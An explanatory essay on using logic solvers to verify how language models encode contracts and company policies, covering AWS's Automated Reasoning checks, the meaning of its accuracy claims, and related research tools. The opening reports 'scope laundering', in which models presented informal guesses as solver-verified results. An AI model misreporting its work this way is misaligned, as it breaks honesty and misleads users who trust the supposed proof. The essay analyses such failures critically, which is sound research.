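The most worrying failure is what the researchers call "scope laundering", in which the model reasons informally and presents its answer as the solver's. The prompt told the model to classify each item by running the solver, but in many cases the model labelled a statement as entailed or contradicted, and the result was neutral when the researchers ran the code. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when cases with invalid code are excluded. These rates probably understate the problem, because they miss cases where the model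 skipped the solver but guessed its result correctly.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the models could run a solver. If they couldn't, the prompt asked for something impossible, though a model could still have replied that it had not run the code. In either case, the surrounding software should run the solver and take the result directly from it, a straightforward fix that requires no legal knowledge.

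An answer can be right even when the formulas don't support it. In the case of the drawings, a model might wrongly report that the solver had confirmed the restriction, and a lawyer who found the purpose stated elsewhere in the agreement would still agree that the restriction applies. But someone who trusts the supposed proof has no reason to look for the assumption behind the answer.

In the second failure, "implicit constraint blindness", the formulas do settle the question and the solver answers it correctly, but the model misses part of what the formulas imply. For example, a formula might state that there is one officer who approves every disclosure. This implies that no disclosure goes unapproved, but a model might read it as saying only that such an officer exists. This failure was much rarer, at 0.7% to 4.4%.

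The third failure is faulty solver code, such as code that mixes incompatible types. The models had three attempts to repair it, after which between 0% (Claude) and 28.7% (Llama) was still invalid. These figures include code with contradictory premises, from which the solver could have proved anything. Invalid code lowers the scores in the last column, but it is the least dangerous of the three failures because the user can see that there is no valid answer.

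### Who supplies the missing assumption

An encoding that contains only what the clause states will not support conclusions that nearly every lawyer would accept. A company that checked hundreds of agreements this way would get so many neutral results that its staff would probably start ignoring them.

Letting the encoder add assumptions creates a different problem. *Know Your Limits* prompted the models to write assumptions from the legal context as formulas. One encoding of a clause requiring each party to return materials on request added rules about permissions and about duties that survive the end of the agreement, none of which were in the clause. With enough such additions, the encoder can decide the case before the solver starts. Guintchev and colleagues objected to programmers doing this with driving-time rules, and the same objection applies to a language model.

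Only some of the missing assumptions, however, call for legal judgment. Some are questions of fact. Someone could check whether an agreement states the purpose of a disclosure by reading the rest of it, but the models were given only a passage. Others are matters of wording, such as that "Recipient" and "Receiving Party" are the same person, which hardly anyone would dispute. Still others come from general law. Lawyers normally assume that a contract doesn't oblige anyone to do something illegal, but an encoding has to include this explicitly.

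*Know Your Limits* proposes having the solver look for the smallest sets of assumptions that would change a neutral result to "entailed" or "contradicted", and showing only those to a lawyer. For the clause on use, the system would ask the lawyer only whether the agreement states the purpose for which the information was disclosed. If it does, the system adds the assumption and the statement follows. If it doesn't, the result stays neutral, and the company knows that the restriction it wanted may be missing.

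This seems better than hiding the assumptions or banning them. The question is short, the lawyer can answer it by looking at the agreement, and anyone who later doubts the result can see which assumptions it depends on. The approach would also have helped with the pretzel bakery, where the assumption "the 42 days start at closing" should have been on a list for Eva and Chris to approve.

The proposal is untested and has some obvious difficulties. The smallest assumption that makes a statement follow is often the statement itself, so the system must offer more general assumptions that a lawyer can judge independently. If a language model suggests these, it may miss the one that matters. A lawyer who has approved 80 harmless assumptions in a row may also approve the next one without reading it.

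A company can resolve an ambiguity in its own policy by rewriting it, but a contract has at least two parties, and the lawyer who approves an assumption usually works for one of them. The manufacturer's lawyer might accept that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, while the supplier's lawyer denies it. A list of assumptions can't settle that dispute, but if the parties see the list before signing, they can add a sentence naming the purpose.

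## Company and security policies: Amazon's automated reasoning checks

A company encoding its own refund or leave policy has an advantage over the parties to a contract, because it can decide what the policy means and rewrite any unclear passage. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. The customer uploads a policy, language models encode it, and a solver checks a chatbot's answers against the encoding. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) announced a trial version and gave the example of personnel rules that depend on an employee's location, performance and length of service. The full service opened in August 2025.

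### From a policy document to a verdict

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, explains how the service works.

The system splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. The system then combines the results and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Merging carries the same risk as the matching step in Vernie and Grabmair's experiment, since a wrong match turns two concepts into one. From a 274-page document, the system produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At one minute per rule, a person would need more than 24 hours to read all the rules.

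AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example of a well-formed rule:

(isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave

The rule is a one-way implication (a single arrow), so it doesn't exclude people who fail to meet its condition. The solver therefore can't confirm a chatbot's answer that a part-time employee isn't eligible.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the policy's variables. Each translation consists of facts, such as age(Ada) = 70, and a conclusion, such as half(Ada). The solver then compares the translations. By default, all three must support the same claim before the service will rule on it. There are seven possible verdicts, shown here with examples from the swimming pool:

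| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The policy and the facts entail the conclusion | "You're 70 and have no season ticket, so you pay half price." |
| Invalid | They entail the opposite | "You're 70 and have a season ticket, so you pay half price." |
| Satisfiable | They entail neither | "You're 70, so you pay half price." |
| Impossible | The facts contradict the policy, or the policy contradicts itself | A visitor aged −5, if the encoding rules out negative ages |
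| Translation ambiguous | The models' translations differ | "You have a pass, so you pay full price," if only some models treat a pass as a season ticket |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for the text | "The water is warm today." |
| Too complex | The text is too long or complicated to process | A long answer with hundreds of connected claims |

The solver tests for "impossible" before "valid", so contradictory premises can't lead to an approval.

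An answer can be valid and still be wrong about something the policy has no variable for. AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is real, the claim may pass. The service only reports its verdict, so the customer's software has to decide whether to show the answer, revise it or pass the question to a person.

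### Is $35.40 enough?

An and colleagues illustrate the service with an invented park. Admission is $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can use credits for up to half of their final admission. Each credit is worth $1, and the park sells them in batches of five for $3, but anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A federal tax of 10% "applies to the final expense".

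A visitor over 65 asks whether $35.40 is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. Without credits, that is correct:

Fee: 0.6 × 37.50 + 10 = $32.50

Total with tax: 1.1 × 32.50 = $35.75

Credits reduce the discount, so the fee rises to 0.75 × 37.50 + 10 = $38.125. But the visitor can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash, spending $32.125. With 10% tax, the total is $35.34, which is within the budget. When An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to check the chatbot's answer, both approved it. The models assumed that a smaller discount made credits a bad deal and didn't work out the price. (Both are well behind the models of late 2026.)

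The service returned "satisfiable" rather than "invalid" because the visitor could also choose to buy no credits. Most people would consider "no" the wrong answer if there is any way to get in. The service's logic lacks "for some" and "for all", so it can't directly express the claim that *some* number of credits would be enough.

The result also depends on what "final expense" means. An and colleagues apply the tax to the money the visitor spends. If the tax falls on the $38.125 fee instead, it comes to $3.81 and the total is $35.94, so the chatbot was right. Another ambiguity can reverse the answer again. The encoding appears to use one variable for both the credits a visitor buys and the credits they use, but nothing in the policy prevents a visitor from buying 20 credits for $12 and using 19 of them, which is just under half the fee.

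| Credits | Total if the tax falls on money spent | Total if the tax falls on the fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35.75 | $35.75 |
| Buy 15, use 15 | $35.34 | $35.94 |
| Buy 20, use 19 | $34.24 | $34.94 |

(The second reading of the tax and the last row are our own calculations, not the paper's.)

All three translations of the chatbot's answer were identical, so the service gave them the highest confidence score, 1.0. But the three models translated only the question and the answer. The encoding of the policy had already fixed the meaning of "final expense", so the translations had no reason to differ on it. Vernie and Grabmair's method, which compares several encodings of the rules themselves, would have been more likely to expose the ambiguity.

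### What the 99% measures

AWS's launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated both claims in June 2026. Faye's *AWS executives* (2026) reports that in December, AWS executives were still promoting "provable trust".

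Neither notice explains how AWS measured accuracy. In An and colleagues' paper, the figure above 99% is for what they call soundness, which is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. They tested the service on 377 correct answers to questions about policy documents and 186 answers that it should not approve. They had made most of the 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition. The service checked every answer three times, using encodings that nobody had corrected by hand. Of the 1,689 decisions, ten were wrong approvals:

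Soundness: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

The service approved 179 answers, and 5.6% of those approvals were wrong. It approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that are right, was 42.4%.

A checker that approves nothing would have a soundness of 100%. The table compares the service with such a checker and with language models that judged the answers directly.

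| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Correct answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| AWS service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judgments, all agreeing | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% | 98.2% |
| One language model with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 55.0% | 97.1% |
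| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 100% |

Much of the service's lead in soundness comes from approving so few answers. Of the answers it approved, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.3% for the single language model, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 wrong approvals but also 148 right ones.

An and colleagues say they chose this measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and mainly want to know how likely any given request is to lead to a wrong approval. In finance or healthcare, a wrong approval can do real harm, whereas a rejected answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or to an employee. The researchers acknowledge that a checker can raise its soundness score by refusing to decide, so they also report the share of correct answers it approves.

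These are sensible reasons for a company choosing a checker, but a customer who has just received an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong. That rate depends partly on how often the chatbot gives answers that the service should reject. In the test, a third of the answers were of this kind. If the share were only 10% and the service's error rates stayed the same, about 1.3% of approved answers would be wrong.

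Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If a chatbot is right 99.5% of the time, a checker that approves everything has a soundness of 99.5%. In the abstract of the first version of *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) treat soundness above 99% as a sign of a "near-zero false positive rate", but high soundness doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate. The checker that approves everything has a false positive rate of 100%, because it approves every wrong answer. The AWS service's false positive rate in the test was low, at 1.8%.

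"Provable assurance" is a separate claim. The service returns "valid" only when the solver has proved that the conclusion follows from the encoded policy and the translated facts, so it had a proof for each of the ten wrong approvals. Unless the solver had a bug or the test was mislabeled, each error came from encoding the policy or translating the answer.

An and colleagues also tested whether chatbots can use the verdicts to improve their answers. When an answer is "satisfiable", the service provides one situation in which it is right and another in which it is wrong, and the chatbot can add the missing condition. With policies from six businesses, which people had helped refine, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The service judged the revised answers, so this doesn't show how many were correct. Each round also gives the chatbot another chance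 to get a wrong answer approved. The main test included 14 questions that the documents did not answer. After up to ten rounds, the service had approved an answer to one of them, while the method that required three language-model judgments to agree had approved answers to nine, and three other methods had approved answers to all 14.

### Vetting an airline's refund policy

To find out how much human review helps, An and colleagues encoded Ryanair's refund policy, spent several hours correcting the encoding, and tested the original and corrected versions on 62 answers.

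| | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Right approvals | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong approvals | 2 | 0 |
| Correct answers approved | 25% | 45.5% |
| Soundness | 96.8% | 100% |

The improvement in soundness comes from two answers. Even if the 20 approvals were a random sample, finding no mistakes among them would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 14% of approvals are wrong. The reviewers had also held back only about a third of the tests, so they may have used the rest while correcting the encoding. The increase in the share of correct answers approved is more impressive, although the vetted encoding still approved fewer than half of them.

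One of the problems that the reviewers found was a missed exception. The policy begins by stating that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The system had encoded the two passages separately:

(operated ∧ ¬travelled) → ¬refund

denied_boarding → refund

If a passenger was denied boarding on a flight that operated, the first rule excludes a refund and the second grants one. When the chatbot correctly told such a passenger that they could get a refund, the service returned "impossible" and displayed both rules. Adding ¬denied_boarding to the first rule's conditions removes the contradiction.

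The reviewers could see this mistake because the system had encoded both passages. If the system had missed the list of exceptions, the service could have marked an answer as "valid" even though it wrongly refused such a passenger a refund.

Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a refund for delays of at least five hours, but doesn't specify whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it. It also doesn't specify what happens if someone dies on the day of travel rather than before it. Ryanair could settle both questions by adding a sentence. Other customers have to find such gaps in their own policies, and AWS has added several tools to help.

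The user guide describes a report that scores how much of the document the encoding covers and links each rule to the sentences it came from. This could reveal a skipped list of exceptions. Another tool generates scenarios, which are combinations of facts from the encoding, and the user judges whether each could really happen. An expert on the policy can judge the scenarios without reading any logic. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates the tool with a mortgage policy. If the airline's encoding had lacked only the rule on denied boarding, a scenario in which a passenger denied boarding gets no refund would have alerted the reviewer. But if the encoding also had no variable for denied boarding, no scenario could have included it.

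Since November 2025, the service has also been able to write test questions and answers from the customer's document, as described in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced two ways to repair an encoding automatically. One finds changes that would make the encoding pass the customer's tests. The other rewrites variable descriptions so that the models' translations differ less often.

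Both save work, but they can also make an encoding look better than it is. Tests that a model wrote from the same document may contain the same misreading as the encoding, and clearer descriptions of variables may just lead the three models to agree on a wrong translation. Someone who knows the policy still has to write some of the tests and review the changes.

### Strict enough to enforce, loose enough to rely on

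The AWS service has its users correct a single encoding. Acar and Goldweber, who also did their work at AWS, start with several possible encodings and choose among them based on how someone will use the result.

Suppose a notice leaves it unclear whether children must be 8 or 10 to swim alone. An attendant who enforces a minimum age of 10 will never admit a child whom the rule excludes. A parent who wants to know what the rule guarantees can assume only that no child under 8 is swimming alone. A formula that someone enforces should therefore be at least as strict as the intent, and one that someone relies on should be no stricter than the intent:

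enforced formula → intent → relied-on formula

Neither formula has to match the intent exactly, so this is an easier goal than a faithful encoding.

In Acar and Goldweber's payment example, the language model offered four readings of "authenticated". A solver can arrange these by strictness. Mutual TLS with a signed payment token and mutual TLS with an approved network address are both stricter than mutual TLS alone, which is stricter than any valid credential. To find a formula to enforce, the method starts with the strictest ones and tries to relax them one step at a time. At each step, the solver writes a formula for the extra cases that the looser version would allow. For the step that drops the token, these are the cases that satisfy:

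mutual_tls ∧ ¬token

Here, `token` means that every request carries a payment token. A language model then judges whether these cases would still comply with the original sentence in its context. If the service processes card payments, an industry standard requires proof of authorization specifically for payments, so the model rejects the step and `token` stays in the formula. A second search starts with the loosest formula and tightens it as long as the original sentence still implies the stricter version.

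The results depend on the context:

| Context | Safe to enforce | Safe to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments on an open network | Mutual TLS and a payment token | The same |
| Rules that require two independent layers of security | Mutual TLS with either a token or an approved address | Mutual TLS |
| Trusted internal network | Any valid credential on every request | A valid credential on every request that actually arrives |

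In the first context, the two searches meet and nothing remains ambiguous. In the second, they leave a gap for systems with mutual TLS and some other second layer, so an engineer has to decide whether another kind of second layer would be acceptable. In the third, the gap is a service that has no checks in place and hasn't yet received any requests. Because there have been no requests, it is true that every request so far was authenticated, but the first one to arrive might not be.

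Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 rules for configuring AWS systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten formulas for each rule. For 44 rules, all ten formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert judged the selected formulas against how AWS treated compliant and non-compliant configurations.

| Method of choosing a formula | Matched the expert's | Stricter than necessary | Too loose | Chose none |
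|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step search | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model picks the most consistent formula | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Model judges each formula separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

One of the rules requires all methods (the operations that a web interface offers) to have logging turned on. The largest group of equivalent formulas, four of the ten, accepted an interface with no methods configured, because a requirement on all methods is vacuously true when there are none. Three looser formulas also accepted it, and the remaining three required at least one method. AWS treats an interface with no logging at all as a violation, but the majority vote chose the version that accepts it, while the search chose the stricter one.

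The last row of the table suggests that the small steps matter. The same language model did much worse when it compared a whole formula with the original sentence than when it judged only the cases where two formulas gave different results.

The method did make mistakes in a larger study. Acar and Goldweber added altered versions of the 64 rules, which gave them 152 statements with differing formulas. A language model reviewed the selections and flagged 13, and the researchers confirmed that all 13 were too loose. In ten cases, none of the available formulas was strict enough. The search should have reported this, but the software had skipped the check on its starting point. The other three were errors of judgment by the language model. If the ten count as refusals to choose, the method was safe for 149 of the 152 statements (98.0%). The software did produce formulas for those ten, however,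 and counting them as errors gives 139 (91.4%). Both figures may be too high, because the researchers inspected only the flagged selections.

Two of the three misjudgments concerned a requirement to set encryption to "ENABLED". The selected formulas also accepted "enabled" in lower case, because the model reasoned that the sentence doesn't specify capital letters. AWS's definition of the setting allows only capitals, and the lower-case version leaves the data unencrypted. The third concerned a rule for short programs typed directly into a configuration file. The rule ended with "(Node.js and Python only)", which the model interpreted as limiting the rule to programs in those two languages, so the formula placed no limits on Java programs. AWS accepts only those two languages for such programs. The model's reading is defensible, and someone would need to know how AWS works to reject it.

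Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the selected formula is strict enough, as long as the language model never accepts a step it should reject. To test this assumption, they used the expert's formulas to check the 30 steps the model had accepted in the 20 cases. The solver confirmed 22, refuted one, and could not settle the other seven. The refuted step didn't affect the final choice. The same model had also written the candidate formulas and reviewed the selections in the larger study, so it could have repeated a misreading at every stage.

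Being safe in this sense is also easy if strictness isn't penalized. In the larger study, a method that combined all ten formulas for each rule would have scored 152 out of 152 on the researchers' automatic measure, much as a checker that approves nothing gets 100% for soundness. Acar and Goldweber acknowledge this, and the 18 exact matches show that their method doesn't succeed just by being strict.

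Rules that are too strict do more harm in benefits law than in computer security. A security rule that is too strict blocks a legitimate configuration, and an engineer can fix it. In Colorado, overly strict rules kept women with cancer from getting Medicaid. An agency that enforces a benefits rule must avoid both wrongly refusing and wrongly granting benefits, so it needs the two formulas to agree on every case, or a person to decide the cases where they differ.

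### Showing people what a policy allows

Some policies are in a formal language from the start. Companies that use cloud services write access-control policies, which specify who may read or change which files, and the computer applies them exactly as written. The remaining risk is that the people who wrote a policy misunderstand what it allows. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool called PolicySummarizer to show them. (Hall and Eiers also developed VERIMED, the system that checked the dialysis requirements.)

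In one example, a musician wants to make some songs and lyrics public. The policy first allows access to everything, then denies access to everything except two groups of files. This double negative makes it hard to see what the public can read. A tool called PolicySummarizer calculates the exact set of permitted files and writes it as a pattern, which is more than 4,000 characters long for this policy. A language model shortens the pattern to one line, which shows that the public can read MP3 files in one folder and text files in another. The tool then measures how closely the short pattern matches the exact one, and displays the exact one if the match isn't close enough.

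The researchers asked 41 people, including software engineers and graduate students, to review policies first in their original code and then with the tool. In the hardest task, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests, and had to identify any files that people could no longer access. There were none, and 16 participants (39%) answered correctly using the code, compared with 38 (93%) using the tool. For files that had become accessible, the number of correct answers rose from 18 with the code to 39 with the tool.

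Everyone saw the code first, so some of the improvement may come from looking at the same policies a second time. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised the number of correct answers in the hardest task to between 28 and 29, well short of the actual 38. The tool also nearly gave people the answer, since it directly reports the difference between two policies. But that is its purpose, and the low scores without it show that reading such code is an unreliable way to review it.

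Asking a language model to explain the policy would not have been a good substitute. In a separate experiment, models explained a policy in English and then wrote a new policy from their own explanation. For the models trained to reason step by step, the new policy was equivalent to the original between 36% and 94% of the time, depending on the model. Yet when these models explained the new policy, the explanation was always very similar to the first one, with average similarity scores of 91% to 96%. Someone who compared only the explanations could easily miss a change in who has access. (These models, which include Grok 3, are also well behind those of late 2026.)

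PolicySummarizer's summaries can be incomplete if the user accepts an imperfect match. A short pattern might cover 99% of the permitted files and leave out the one folder that should have been private. Vatsa and colleagues therefore recommend requiring a perfect match when security is critical.
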